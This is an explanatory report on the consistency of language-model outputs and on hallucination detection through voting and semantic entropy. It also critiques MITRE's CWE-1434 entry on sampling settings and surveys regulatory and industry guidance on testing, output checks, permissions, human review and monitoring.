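Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest models did not reliably do better on both tests. A broader reliability score, which also covers how agents handle changed conditions and how well their stated confidence predicts their success, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy. Across runs, the agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but take them in a different order.

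Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of approaching a task, so their runs differ more. The consistency formula may also contribute, because it gives the highest score to an agent that fails every time. If an agent's success rate on a task improves from 10% to 60%, its consistency on that task falls from 0.64 to 0.04. Consistency can therefore stay flat while the number of tasks that an agent solves every time rises. All-k success would show that rise.

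The study used only one set of tools and instructions per test, and the τ-bench results rest on few tasks because 24 of the original 50 contained errors. Testing at temperature zero may also make the agents look more consistent than they would be at their most accurate settings. How much consistency operators need depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

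### Majority voting

Variation between runs can also help find the right answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model answer each question 40 times, writing out its working. They sampled at a moderate temperature, 0.7 for the largest model, so that the working differed between responses. A program then took only the final answer from each response and returned the most common one.

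Sampling 40 answers and choosing the most common one raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. A much smaller model, UL2-20B, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. The method takes 40 times as much computation as generating a single answer, and it works only when a program can tell whether two answers are the same.

Voting can pick the right answer even if most of the samples are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and whose wrong answers are scattered. In 40 samples, the right answer would get about 12 votes. If the other 28 were spread over ten wrong answers, each would get about three. But if 16 of the 28 agreed on one wrong answer, that answer would win. The *Guide* says that accuracy always rises with more samples, but this can't be true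 when the model's most common answer is wrong, because more samples make that answer more likely to win.

Voting amplifies the answer the model gives most often. For a question with two possible answers, the majority of nine samples is right 90% of the time if each sample is right 70% of the time, but only 10% of the time if each is right 30% of the time.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured both effects on 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for a small Qwen model and on 65.7% for a small Llama model. These losses don't show in the average accuracy, which rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a minority of problems improved by a lot.

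Developers sometimes add a check that can overrule the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting the wrong answers that the check corrects separately from the right answers that it spoils. A check that corrects ten answers and spoils eight produces a net gain of two, but eight questions that voting had answered correctly now get wrong answers. A check that chooses among the samples cannot help if none of them is right.

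### Semantic entropy

Counting votes is difficult when answers are whole sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes a method that handles this. The method estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong, so that the software can warn the user or decline to answer.

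The model first answers the question ten times at temperature 1. A second model then compares the answers and groups two together if each implies the other. The last step is to calculate the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of group c, which the software can estimate as the group's share of the ten answers. The semantic entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 1.09 if they split into groups of four, three and three, and 2.30 if all ten have different meanings.

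Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so a perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which counts differences in wording as uncertainty.

The method can detect some errors that greedy decoding would repeat, such as a wrong date for a birthday that the model never learned. At temperature 1, the model gives different dates across runs, and the high entropy shows that it is guessing.

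Mistakes in grouping can cause false alarms. A Llama model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. Both were right, but the software put them in separate groups and flagged the answer.

Two biographies can mention different facts without contradicting each other, so longer texts need extra steps. The software splits the text into single claims and, for each claim, writes questions that the claim would answer. The model answers each question three times, and the software calculates the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims that GPT-4 made about 21 little-known people, this method worked better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

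Repeating a test many times takes a lot of compute. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed using a probe instead, a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input and needs less compute.

### When every sample is wrong in the same way

Voting and semantic entropy treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right, so they miss errors that the model repeats. Farquhar acknowledged this when the University of Oxford (2024) announced semantic entropy: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

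In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) found that all ten responses were identical for about 12% of Llama-3-8B's hallucinations on a set of general-knowledge questions, so the semantic entropy was zero in those cases. Across three small models and three question sets, the method scored between 0.66 and 0.78, somewhat below the 2024 average.

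Li and colleagues then trained the models to vary their answers more, hoping that a model's answers would conflict when it was wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, the score rose from 0.73 to as much as 0.84. However, ordinary fine-tuning on the same task raised it to 0.80, so the added variety accounts for only part of the gain.

Reasoning models may make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with their reasoning mode on and off, using 74,944 samples from five tests. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. This could be partly because reasoning solves the easier questions and leaves those with a tempting wrong answer, though the effect remained in all nine comparisons limited to questions that the model got wrong in both modes.

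Giving more weight to confident answers did not fix this. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test, and none beat a plain vote after he corrected for the number of comparisons. In some cases, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be right with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on.

Semantic entropy may also miss false claims that follow other false claims in a long answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in the preprint *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a series, and the later ones were almost four times as common. He argues that once a false claim is in the text, the model's uncertainty soon drops again and its later claims build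 on the false one. For example, after giving someone the wrong profession, a model may name an employer that fits it with little uncertainty. A detector that flags the first false claim should therefore also prompt a check of the claims that follow.

Agreement between samples can't replace a check against something outside the model. If a model invents the same package name in all ten runs, for example, that name wins any vote and the semantic entropy of the answers is zero. Looking the name up in the package registry will show that the package doesn't exist, unless someone has since registered the name.

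## MITRE's software-weakness entry on model settings

*CWE-1434*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, treats badly chosen sampling settings as a security weakness. MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The entry's safeguards also include an independent check of package names. Its advice on testing is sensible, but its worked example recommends a specific low temperature. The evidence only partly supports this recommendation, and many of the newest commercial models don't accept that setting.

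### Weaknesses and vulnerabilities

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of weaknesses, the types of mistake that can make software or hardware insecure. Version 5.0, released on October 28, 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). An instance of a weakness in a particular product is called a vulnerability, and vulnerabilities are listed separately in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). For example, CVE-2014-0160 is Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read private data from a server's memory. Heartbleed is an instance of CWE-125, in which a program reads beyond the data it should be using.

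Lily Wong of MITRE submitted CWE-1434 on June 28, 2024, and an AI working group developed most of it between February and August 2025. MITRE published it in version 4.18 on September 9, 2025, and it was the only new AI-related weakness announced for that version (MITRE, 2025). The only change recorded since then was to its links with other entries, on April 30, 2026. Version 4.20 came out the same day and added a view of weaknesses in AI products. MITRE lists CWE-1434 there alongside prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads.

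### What the entry covers

A product has this weakness if it relies on a generative model whose inference parameters produce "an unacceptably high rate of erroneous or unexpected outputs". MITRE gives no figure for "unacceptably high", so the same setting can be a weakness in one product and not in another. A temperature of 1.5 might suit a tool that suggests opening lines for stories but not one that writes installation commands.

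The direct consequence is inaccurate, misleading or nonsensical output. If other software acts on that output, the error spreads. The error becomes a security problem when the output is used in a security-critical operation or decision.

MITRE describes three ways the weakness can get into a product. Developers may choose training settings without checking their effects, someone may adjust the model at deployment to improve performance without testing it thoroughly, or an update may change the model's behaviour without anyone re-evaluating it. MITRE also lists three mitigations, which correspond loosely to these causes: testing extensively when tuning the parameters, monitoring the model in use and continuing to adjust it, and documenting the settings.

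MITRE suggests detecting the weakness by changing the parameters and comparing the results, either automatically or by hand, and by checking whether the tokens are distributed as expected. It rates both methods as only moderately effective, because outputs vary so much that no set of tests can cover them all.

The entry confuses running a model with training it. MITRE writes that temperature, top-p and top-k affect the "learning rate" and that wrong settings can cause a failure to converge during training. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model's internal numbers, and training converges when further steps stop improving the model. These three sampling settings don't change those numbers, except indirectly in reinforcement learning, which MITRE doesn't mention. The difference matters because an operator can change a temperature in seconds, while correcting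 a bad learning rate means training the model again.

### The example: from 1.5 to 0.2

MITRE illustrates the weakness with a coding assistant that behaves normally at its default temperature of 1, on a scale from 0 to 2. Its configuration file sets the temperature to 1.5, which makes it much more likely to invent packages and so exposes users to slopsquatting. The corrected file sets the temperature to 0.2. (Both files have a comma where the format requires a colon, so neither would load as printed.)

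MITRE writes that nobody can know the best temperature in advance, so developers have to find it by testing. If the value is too low, the model may be less able to solve rare problems that its training data doesn't reflect. Even a very low value leaves "a small chance" of an invented package name. MITRE therefore also recommends independently checking that each package exists, is not obsolete and comes from a trusted source.

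There is fairly good evidence that a temperature of 1.5 is a bad choice. In the only study the entry cites, Spracklen and colleagues saw a sharp rise in invented packages above 1 in OpenAI's models, and some of the open models La Rosa tested broke down at 1.3.

The evidence for setting the temperature as low as 0.2 is weaker. The OpenAI models did almost as well at 1 as at 0, so returning to the default would probably have brought most of the benefit. Even greedy decoding improved the models that Djire and colleagues tested only modestly on average. Low temperatures do suit some tasks, such as the server configuration that Hassan and colleagues tested and, for some models, Gerstmayr and colleagues' mechanics simulations.

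"A small chance" is too optimistic for some models, because those that Djire and colleagues tested still invented about a quarter of their packages under greedy decoding. MITRE notes that a model may invent the same name regularly, but doesn't mention that a lower temperature can make the model repeat that name more often. The independent check therefore matters more than lowering the temperature from 1.5 to 0.2, although the example presents the check as an addition. The check's three conditions are also stricter than a simple registry lookup.

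The Java study by Donato and colleagues gives some support to the warning about lost capability, since high temperatures helped when GPT-4o had ten attempts at each method. MITRE doesn't mention another risk of low temperatures, the loops that Pipis and colleagues observed in reasoning models. A temperature of 0.2 could itself cause a high rate of unexpected outputs in such a model.

### Why there are no recorded cases

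MITRE says it knows of no clear example of this weakness among CVE records. It suggests that the weakness may be under-reported because vulnerability reports tend to describe the damage, such as an attacker running code, rather than the setting that contributed to it. Outside researchers also may not be able to see a product's settings. When MITRE added real examples to more than 20 other entries in April 2026, it added none to CWE-1434.

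Both explanations are plausible, but the weakness may also be rare. Developers have little reason to set a coding assistant's temperature to 1.5, and defaults are usually 1.0 or lower. Even with full access, it is hard to prove that a bad setting caused a failure, since the model might have invented the same name at the default temperature. An investigator would have to rerun the request many times at both settings and compare how often the name appears. Until someone documents a case, the entry describes a possible cause of security failures, and its listing is not evidence that attackers have exploited it.

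### Models that no longer accept the setting

OpenAI's GPT-5 mini rejects a temperature of 0.2 with an error message stating that it supports only the default of 1, according to *GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept a temperature only if the developer turns reasoning off by setting the reasoning effort to "none". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists effort levels from "low" to "max" for the company's most capable model, but not "none". EvoLink, a company that offers access to other vendors' models, lists temperature and top-p among the settings that Astra rejects. The table compares these rules with those of Anthropic and Google.

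| Model | What happens to a custom temperature | What the vendor offers or advises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Error unless reasoning is off | Reasoning effort |
| GPT-6 Astra | Error, according to EvoLink | Reasoning effort |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later, Claude Sonnet 5 | Error | Written instructions |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | It takes effect | Keep the default of 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and later Flash models | No effect | Thinking level, written instructions |

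Users may still be able to adjust the temperature on some of OpenAI's cheaper models. OpenAI offers an effort setting of "none" on GPT-6.1 Terra, so that model would accept a temperature if the rule for GPT-5.4 still applies.

Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* advises keeping the temperature at 1.0 because Google optimised Gemini 3's reasoning for that default, whereas earlier models often benefited from tuning. For Google's newer models, *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove the temperature from their requests and choose a thinking level of low, medium or high. *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* advises against setting a temperature on any Gemini 3 model, but the sample code in Google's *Content generation parameters* still sets it to 0 on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

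Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* suggests controlling determinism with the thinking level and a response schema, which specifies the format of the answer, but neither does the same job as the settings they replace. A schema can ensure that an answer has a field for the package name, but the model can still invent the name unless the schema lists the permitted ones. The thinking level changes how much the model reasons, and sampling continues at every level. Customers who need identical answers have lost less than it seems. Anthropic tells those who relied on temperature zero that the setting never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models either.

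### What this means for a rule about settings

MITRE's correction still works for open models that a company runs itself and for older commercial models. With other models, applying it can break a product. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from the chip maker Nvidia, uses a language model to check what goes into and comes out of another model. It set the temperature of these checks to 0.001 for consistency. Pouyanpi (2025) explains in *fix(llm): filter temperature parameter for OpenAI reasoning models* that OpenAI's reasoning models rejected this value, and the checks failed with an error. The fix, which the project adopted in January 2026, leaves out the temperature for those models, so the checks run at 1 and may give different verdicts on the same text.

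Schmalbach notes that requests still succeed when Google's servers ignore the setting, so no error alerts the developer. Intermediaries can also hide the problem. Anthropic returns an error for a custom temperature on Claude Sonnet 5, but OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many vendors, states in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that the value "will be ignored" in requests it handles. An auditor who finds 0.2 in the configuration file could conclude that the product follows MITRE's advice when the model is running at its default. To check, a developer can send an open-ended request, such as one for a random animal, 50 times at each of two very different temperatures. If the answers are equally varied at both, the setting probably has no effect.

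The definition of CWE-1434 is broad enough to cover the newer settings. MITRE names temperature, top-p and top-k only as examples, and reasoning effort also applies when a trained model runs. Anthropic documents a case that seems to fit. If a developer turns reasoning off on Claude Opus 5, the model occasionally writes a command meant for another program into its visible answer as plain text. The program doesn't receive the command, and the user sees text not meant for them. Anthropic's decision to lower Claude Code's default amount of reasoning, which contributed to the complaints in spring 2026, may also fit.

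### A testing procedure

MITRE's advice to find a setting by testing applies whichever settings a vendor allows. Anthropic similarly tells developers who change models to compare reasoning effort levels again on their own tests instead of keeping the old value.

The developer of a coding assistant would first decide what counts as a failure and how often it is acceptable, for example an invented package in at most 1% of answers. The test requests should come from real use and include some unusual problems, since MITRE expects low temperatures to do worst on these. The developer would then run each request several times at the vendor's default setting and at each alternative. Counting unfinished answers and code that fails its tests also helps, because a setting that reduces one kind of failure can increase another.

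The number of runs limits what such a comparison can show. If one setting produces failures in 20% of answers and another in 5%, about 75 answers at each setting give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 3% and 2%, the same chance requires about 3,800 answers at each. A modest test can therefore rule out a harmful setting but can't find the exact best one. Roo Code's *How to Find the Right Temperature for Any Model* (2025) gives 0.72 as the optimal temperature for Gemini 2.5 Pro and rejects 0.7 and 0.8. Distinguishing 0.72 from 0.7 would probably take far more runs than most companies can afford. The article's broader finding that another model, ByteDance's Seed OSS, worked best at a higher temperature, about 1.0 or 1.1, is more believable.

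If no alternative is clearly better, the vendor's default is the sensible choice, since the vendor has usually tested it most. The developer should record the result with the exact model version and prompt, and repeat the test when either changes. The package check should stay in place whatever the result.

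## Guidance from governments, standards bodies and industry

MITRE's weakness entry is mainly about a model's settings. Most other official guidance assumes that a generative model will sometimes produce unexpected output whatever its settings, and focuses on catching that output or limiting its damage. This approach fits the evidence better, because most wrong answers at everyday settings come from what the model has learned. However, most of the guidance is voluntary, and the documents rarely say how much a control reduces errors.

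### Which documents are binding

Of the main documents, only the European Union's AI Act is law. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust to an appropriate level and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that serve as safety components in regulated products such as lifts. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit assessment, and to August 2, 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Providers that break the rules after those dates can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

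In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a Generative AI Profile in July 2024 as a companion to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The profile describes twelve risks and suggests voluntary actions for managing them. President Biden ordered such work in 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still publishes the profile.

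NIST's newer guidance is about testing. In January 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance for technical staff who test language models and agents. In August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposed a four-stage method for organisations that want to design tests around their own goals. The comment period for that draft closed on October 6. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya, built on the January draft in *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automatically graded tests and is written for outside evaluators.

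Two industry documents are also voluntary. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. The 2025 edition includes misinformation, improper output handling and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it needs. The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), an industry group for financial companies, has a catalogue of AI risks that includes an entry titled *Non-Deterministic Behaviour*.

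The UK government's *AI Insights*, updated in December 2025, advises public bodies that build or buy generative AI. A separate, voluntary UK code of practice on AI security became the basis for EN 304 223, a baseline standard from the European standards organisation ETSI. The standard has 13 principles covering a system's whole life, from design to disposal. Companies need not follow it unless a contract or law requires them to.

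National cyber agencies have published two joint guides. The first, from December 2025, covers AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power stations. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released the second, on AI agents, in May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Neither guide is legally binding.

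### What they say about randomness

The FINOS entry deals with randomness most directly. It attributes nondeterminism to sampling, seeds, rounding on graphics chips and slight changes in wording, and warns that a bank could get different risk assessments from identical inputs. It also explains that nondeterminism makes testing harder, because a different test result after a software change may be due to the change or to variation in the model's output. FINOS adds that reproducing earlier behaviour is often impossible without deterministic decoding and tightly controlled inputs.

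The International Network warns testers that outputs still vary at temperature zero because of effects such as batching. The UK's *AI Insights* tells public bodies that unusual results are normal and that they should protect against them, but it doesn't mention temperature. OWASP defines excessive agency by the damage that follows an unexpected output, whatever caused the output. Article 15 of the AI Act requires resilience against "errors, faults or inconsistencies" without mentioning sampling.

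NIST uses the term "confabulation" for hallucination. The term includes false statements presented with confidence, departures from the prompt, and contradictions of something the model wrote earlier in the same context. NIST calls confabulation a natural result of how generative models work, since they imitate the statistical patterns of their training data. Its example of the harm this can cause is a faulty summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. NIST also notes that invented content can be desirable in images, audio and video.

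This explanation covers both chance errors and learned ones, but doesn't separate them. Evaluators should separate them, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), because an operator can target fixes only if an agent keeps failing on the same tasks. NIST's January draft already names random sampling and the choice of test questions as two sources of variation in a score. The comment, which comes from the group behind the agent reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, recommends that evaluators also report how much each task's results vary between runs.

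### Fixed and recorded settings

Keeping the settings constant removes one possible cause of differences between outputs, and recording them lets an engineer repeat a run or see what changed. The International Network asks evaluators to justify their choice of temperature, top-p and top-k, and to record the model version, the provider, the prompt templates and the exact version of the test code. The provider matters because the same model can have materially different capabilities when served by different companies, for example if one stores the weights at lower precision. Evaluators should therefore compare their first results with published scores and investigate any large gap.

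Some models don't let users change the temperature. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) used a temperature of 1.0 for every model it tested, partly because several OpenAI models support no other value. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) queried 21 models at four temperatures, but the GPT-5 models ignored the setting, so their four configurations were effectively identical. Operators should therefore record both the setting they requested and whether the server applied it.

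An evaluator who tries ten temperatures on the same 50 questions and reports the best score will probably overstate how well the model does on new ones, because the chosen temperature may just happen to suit those 50. The International Network therefore recommends tuning settings on 70% to 80% of the questions and keeping the other 20% to 30% for the final score, with a handful set aside for early experiments.

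### Repeated testing

Repeated tests reveal failures that happen only sometimes, letting operators correct them or decide not to release the product. The International Network recommends several trials per question. According to the Princeton researchers, NIST's January draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They argue that repetition should be a basic requirement, and also recommend varying the wording, the data formats and the faults that agents encounter.

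*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reproduced a common type of safety test, using three samples per prompt at temperature zero. All the models scored high, from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1, and several had no failures on a large majority of prompts. These scores are weak evidence of how a model will behave in a service that runs at a higher temperature and receives the same request thousands of times.

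Testers also have to count failed responses that they retry. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the researchers collected new responses when a program couldn't score a response but a retry seemed likely to produce a valid answer, and they continued until fewer than 10% were unscorable. This is reasonable for comparing models' abilities, but in an operator's tests it would hide a fault, because a customer's software might receive the first, unusable response.

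Statistical models can extract more information from repeated results. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at NIST used a method that estimates how difficult each question is and how much each source of variation affects the results. They demonstrated it on 22 models and three tests and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

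### Checks on output by ordinary code

A conventional program can check an output before anyone sees it or other software acts on it. The check gives the same result for the same text every time, so it adds no randomness. It can confirm that a date exists, that a payment is below a limit or that a cited document is in the company's files.

To prevent improper output handling, OWASP advises treating the model like any other untrusted user. For example, if a model writes part of a database command, the application should pass that text to the database as data that can't run as a command, and reject anything in the wrong format. The model can still produce a bad value, but it can't accidentally delete a table. OWASP also recommends checking outputs automatically for misinformation, particularly where the consequences are serious.

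NIST suggests verifying sources and citations before release and during use, reviewing generated code, and filtering out false or harmful content. It allows filters that use fixed rules or another model. A model can assess meaning, which a simple rule can't, but it can make mistakes, and its results may change from run to run. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to compare a model's grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

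### Limited permissions

Limiting permissions restricts what a wrong output can lead to, but doesn't make one less likely. OWASP divides excessive agency into too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. For example, an assistant that summarises email needs to read messages but not send them. If it can't send email, no unexpected output can make it do so, whether the output results from a chance error, a learned error or an attacker's instructions in a message.

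Under ETSI's standard, developers should similarly grant an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. The guide to AI agents covers risks from agents' own behaviour as well as from attackers, according to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*. It recommends building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. Early failures are then likely to do little harm.

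The guide to operational technology is stricter because a wrong command can injure people. It advises against using language models to make safety decisions in industrial plants. An operator could still use one to summarise maintenance records, alongside a separate safety system that the model can't change.

### Human approval

A person can catch an error that no rule anticipated if they see the output before it takes effect and have the knowledge and time to judge it. OWASP recommends that a person approve any high-impact action beforehand. The UK's *AI Insights* says that a person may need to check some or all outputs, depending on the use, and calls human review vital for critical services. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to override its output or stop the system.

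### Monitoring and rollback

Monitoring detects deviations that begin after release, including those caused by a vendor's update or a serving fault. NIST recommends real-time monitoring that alerts a person when outputs depart from the desired standard, and keeping records of errors and near-misses. ETSI tells operators to analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour over time. The *AI Insights* guidance requires testing before any change of model and says that testing a small model isn't enough if the product will run on a larger one.

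An alert helps only if the operator can act on it. The operator can roll the system back to a version that worked, as Anthropic did to stop the Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers. ETSI asks for the ability to restore a known good state. NIST also recommends preparing a fallback, which may be manual work, and deciding in advance what would justify switching a system off. Customers of a hosted model may be unable to roll it back if the vendor has withdrawn the old version, so they need a fallback more.

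The table compares the documents. A dash means the control is not among the document's main recommendations. The table leaves out FINOS because its entry describes the problem without listing controls.

| Document | Settings | Repeated testing | Checks by code | Permissions | Human approval | Monitoring and rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Document changes to parameters | Test before release and regularly afterwards | Filter false or harmful content | Restrict uses that exceed the risk tolerance | Review where models perform poorly | Alerts, criteria for switching off |
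| International Network | Record and justify temperature, top-p and top-k | Several trials per question | Scan logs for cheating and refusals | Isolate tests, remove unneeded internet access | Check a sample of automatic grades | Full logs, comparison with published scores |
| OWASP | – | Adversarial tests | Validate output before other software uses it | Fewest possible functions and rights | Approve high-impact actions | Log actions and limit their rate |
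| UK *AI Insights* | – | Full tests before a change of model | Evaluate responses with suitable metrics | Check what data a tool can reach | Review critical services | Log prompts and responses, investigate anomalies |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Document models and prompts | Retest after major updates | – | Only the rights a system needs | Make outputs easy for people to assess | Analyse logs, restore a known good state |
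| EU AI Act | Declare accuracy and how it was measured | Test against thresholds set in advance | – | – | Power to override or stop | Automatic logs, backup or fail-safe plans |

### A bank assistant that changes its answer

Suppose a bank's staff use an assistant that searches the bank's policies to answer questions. On Monday, an employee asks how long to keep a customer's file after the account closes and gets the answer seven years, which is the bank's policy. On Tuesday, somebody uploads an outdated policy. On Wednesday, a colleague asks the same question and gets the answer five years, because the assistant has retrieved the outdated policy. FINOS gives a similar example, in which the answer to a compliance question depends on which documents the software retrieves and how it combines them.

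Testing after every change to the documents could have caught the error, which testing before launch couldn't because the old policy hadn't been added yet. If the assistant now gives five years as the answer in 30% of runs, a single run would probably miss the problem, but ten runs would almost certainly reveal it.

If the bank skips that test, it can next catch the error after the model has written its answer. A program can check whether a newer version has replaced the cited policy. It can also compare the number of years in the answer with a table that the compliance department maintains. If either check fails, the program withholds the answer and shows the current policy. The version check works for any answer that cites a policy, but the table covers only questions that somebody thought to include.

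Suppose the bank has neither check. The colleague believes the answer and asks the assistant to delete a six-year-old file. The assistant is only allowed to draft a deletion request, so the mistake is still reversible. The request goes to a records manager, who should see the account's closing date and the current policy alongside the request. If the manager sees only the assistant's summary, "past the five-year limit", the request will look correct.

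That night, a monitoring program runs 200 standard questions through the assistant several times each and detects that some answers have changed. According to the logs, the model and settings were the same on both days, but the source document was different. Staff restore Monday's collection of policies and search the logs for other answers that relied on the old document.

Lowering the temperature wouldn't have reliably fixed this error, because the outdated policy in the prompt could have made the wrong number the most probable one. If the logs had shown identical documents on both days, sampling or a change at the vendor would have been a more likely cause, and the next step would have been to run the prompt repeatedly. For a question this common, the bank could also store an approved answer and use it instead of generating one with the model.

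### Evidence that the controls work

NIST's profile lists suggested actions without estimating how much each one reduces errors. The best measurements come from the experiments on invented software packages. Retrieval helped on average but not in every programming language, and self-checking helped only some models. These experiments covered one kind of error, so a bank can't assume that retrieval would reduce wrong answers about its policies by the same proportion.

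Permissions need less evidence, because a properly enforced limit blocks the action every time. Operators have to measure the effect of human review and monitoring in their own service. The Princeton researchers found that a faulty answer key can distort such measurements. When they removed wrongly graded tasks from a customer-service test, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success. With the faulty key, an agent that was confident and right could look overconfident.

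Combining controls may reduce errors less than expected if the controls miss the same ones. Suppose a program misses 20% of wrong answers and a reviewer misses 50%. If their mistakes are independent, 10% of wrong answers get past both. But the reviewer may miss all the plausible wrong answers that the program misses, in which case 20% still get through. Controls that rely on different information, such as a registry lookup and a human reader, are less likely to miss the same errors than two models reading the same text.

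### Objections to the guidance

A common complaint is that the thresholds are vague. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and NIST leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance. Some vagueness is unavoidable, because a single limit wouldn't suit both a slogan generator and a loan assessment. The AI Act partly addresses the problem by requiring providers to test high-risk systems against thresholds set in advance, so they can't choose a limit after seeing the results, though they can still choose a lenient one. The Princeton researchers point to aviation, where the required reliability depends on how serious a failure would be. A bank could do the same by allowing more errors in a summary for staff than in a letter to a customer.

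Repeated tests also cost money. One experiment in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* used 1,376 scientific articles, 21 models and four temperatures. Running each combination once produced 115,584 responses, and running each five times would produce 577,920. Testers can reduce the cost by running a small batch first, measuring how much the results vary, and then calculating how many runs they need for the precision they want, as *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) recommends. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 percentage points, an average accurate to within 2 points takes about 16 runs, and one accurate to within 1 point takes about 62. The right number differs between tests, so copying another team's choice can waste money or give false confidence.

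Small companies may still be unable to afford everything on the list. The International Network accepts that it is unclear which practices they should put first, and whether a cheaper test counts as good practice. The bank example suggests that they can start with permissions and simple checks by code, which cost little per answer and work whatever caused the error. They can then focus repeated tests on the requests where a mistake would do the most harm.

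Human reviewers may approve outputs out of habit. NIST warns that automation bias, or excessive deference to automated systems, can make the risk from confabulation worse. If 2% of answers are wrong, a reviewer sees 49 correct answers for every wrong one, and careful reading soon seems pointless. The AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay aware of this tendency, but awareness alone may not help much. Sending reviewers fewer cases, such as only irreversible actions and answers that failed a check, probably helps more.

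NIST also suggests recording how often people override the system. A low rate can mean either that the model makes few errors or that reviewers have stopped checking. The operator can find out which by occasionally inserting answers known to be wrong. If reviewers catch only 3 out of 20, their approval gives little protection against errors.

Companies can ignore voluntary guidance, and the AI Act won't fill all the gaps. It treats a system that scores loan applicants as high-risk, but probably not an assistant that answers staff questions about record-keeping. Customers can make voluntary practices binding by writing them into contracts. The US government may do some of this as a buyer. NIST has announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during procurement. A bank can likewise require a vendor to give advance notice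 of model changes, keep the previous version available for a fixed period, and share the results of repeated tests, including the number of runs.
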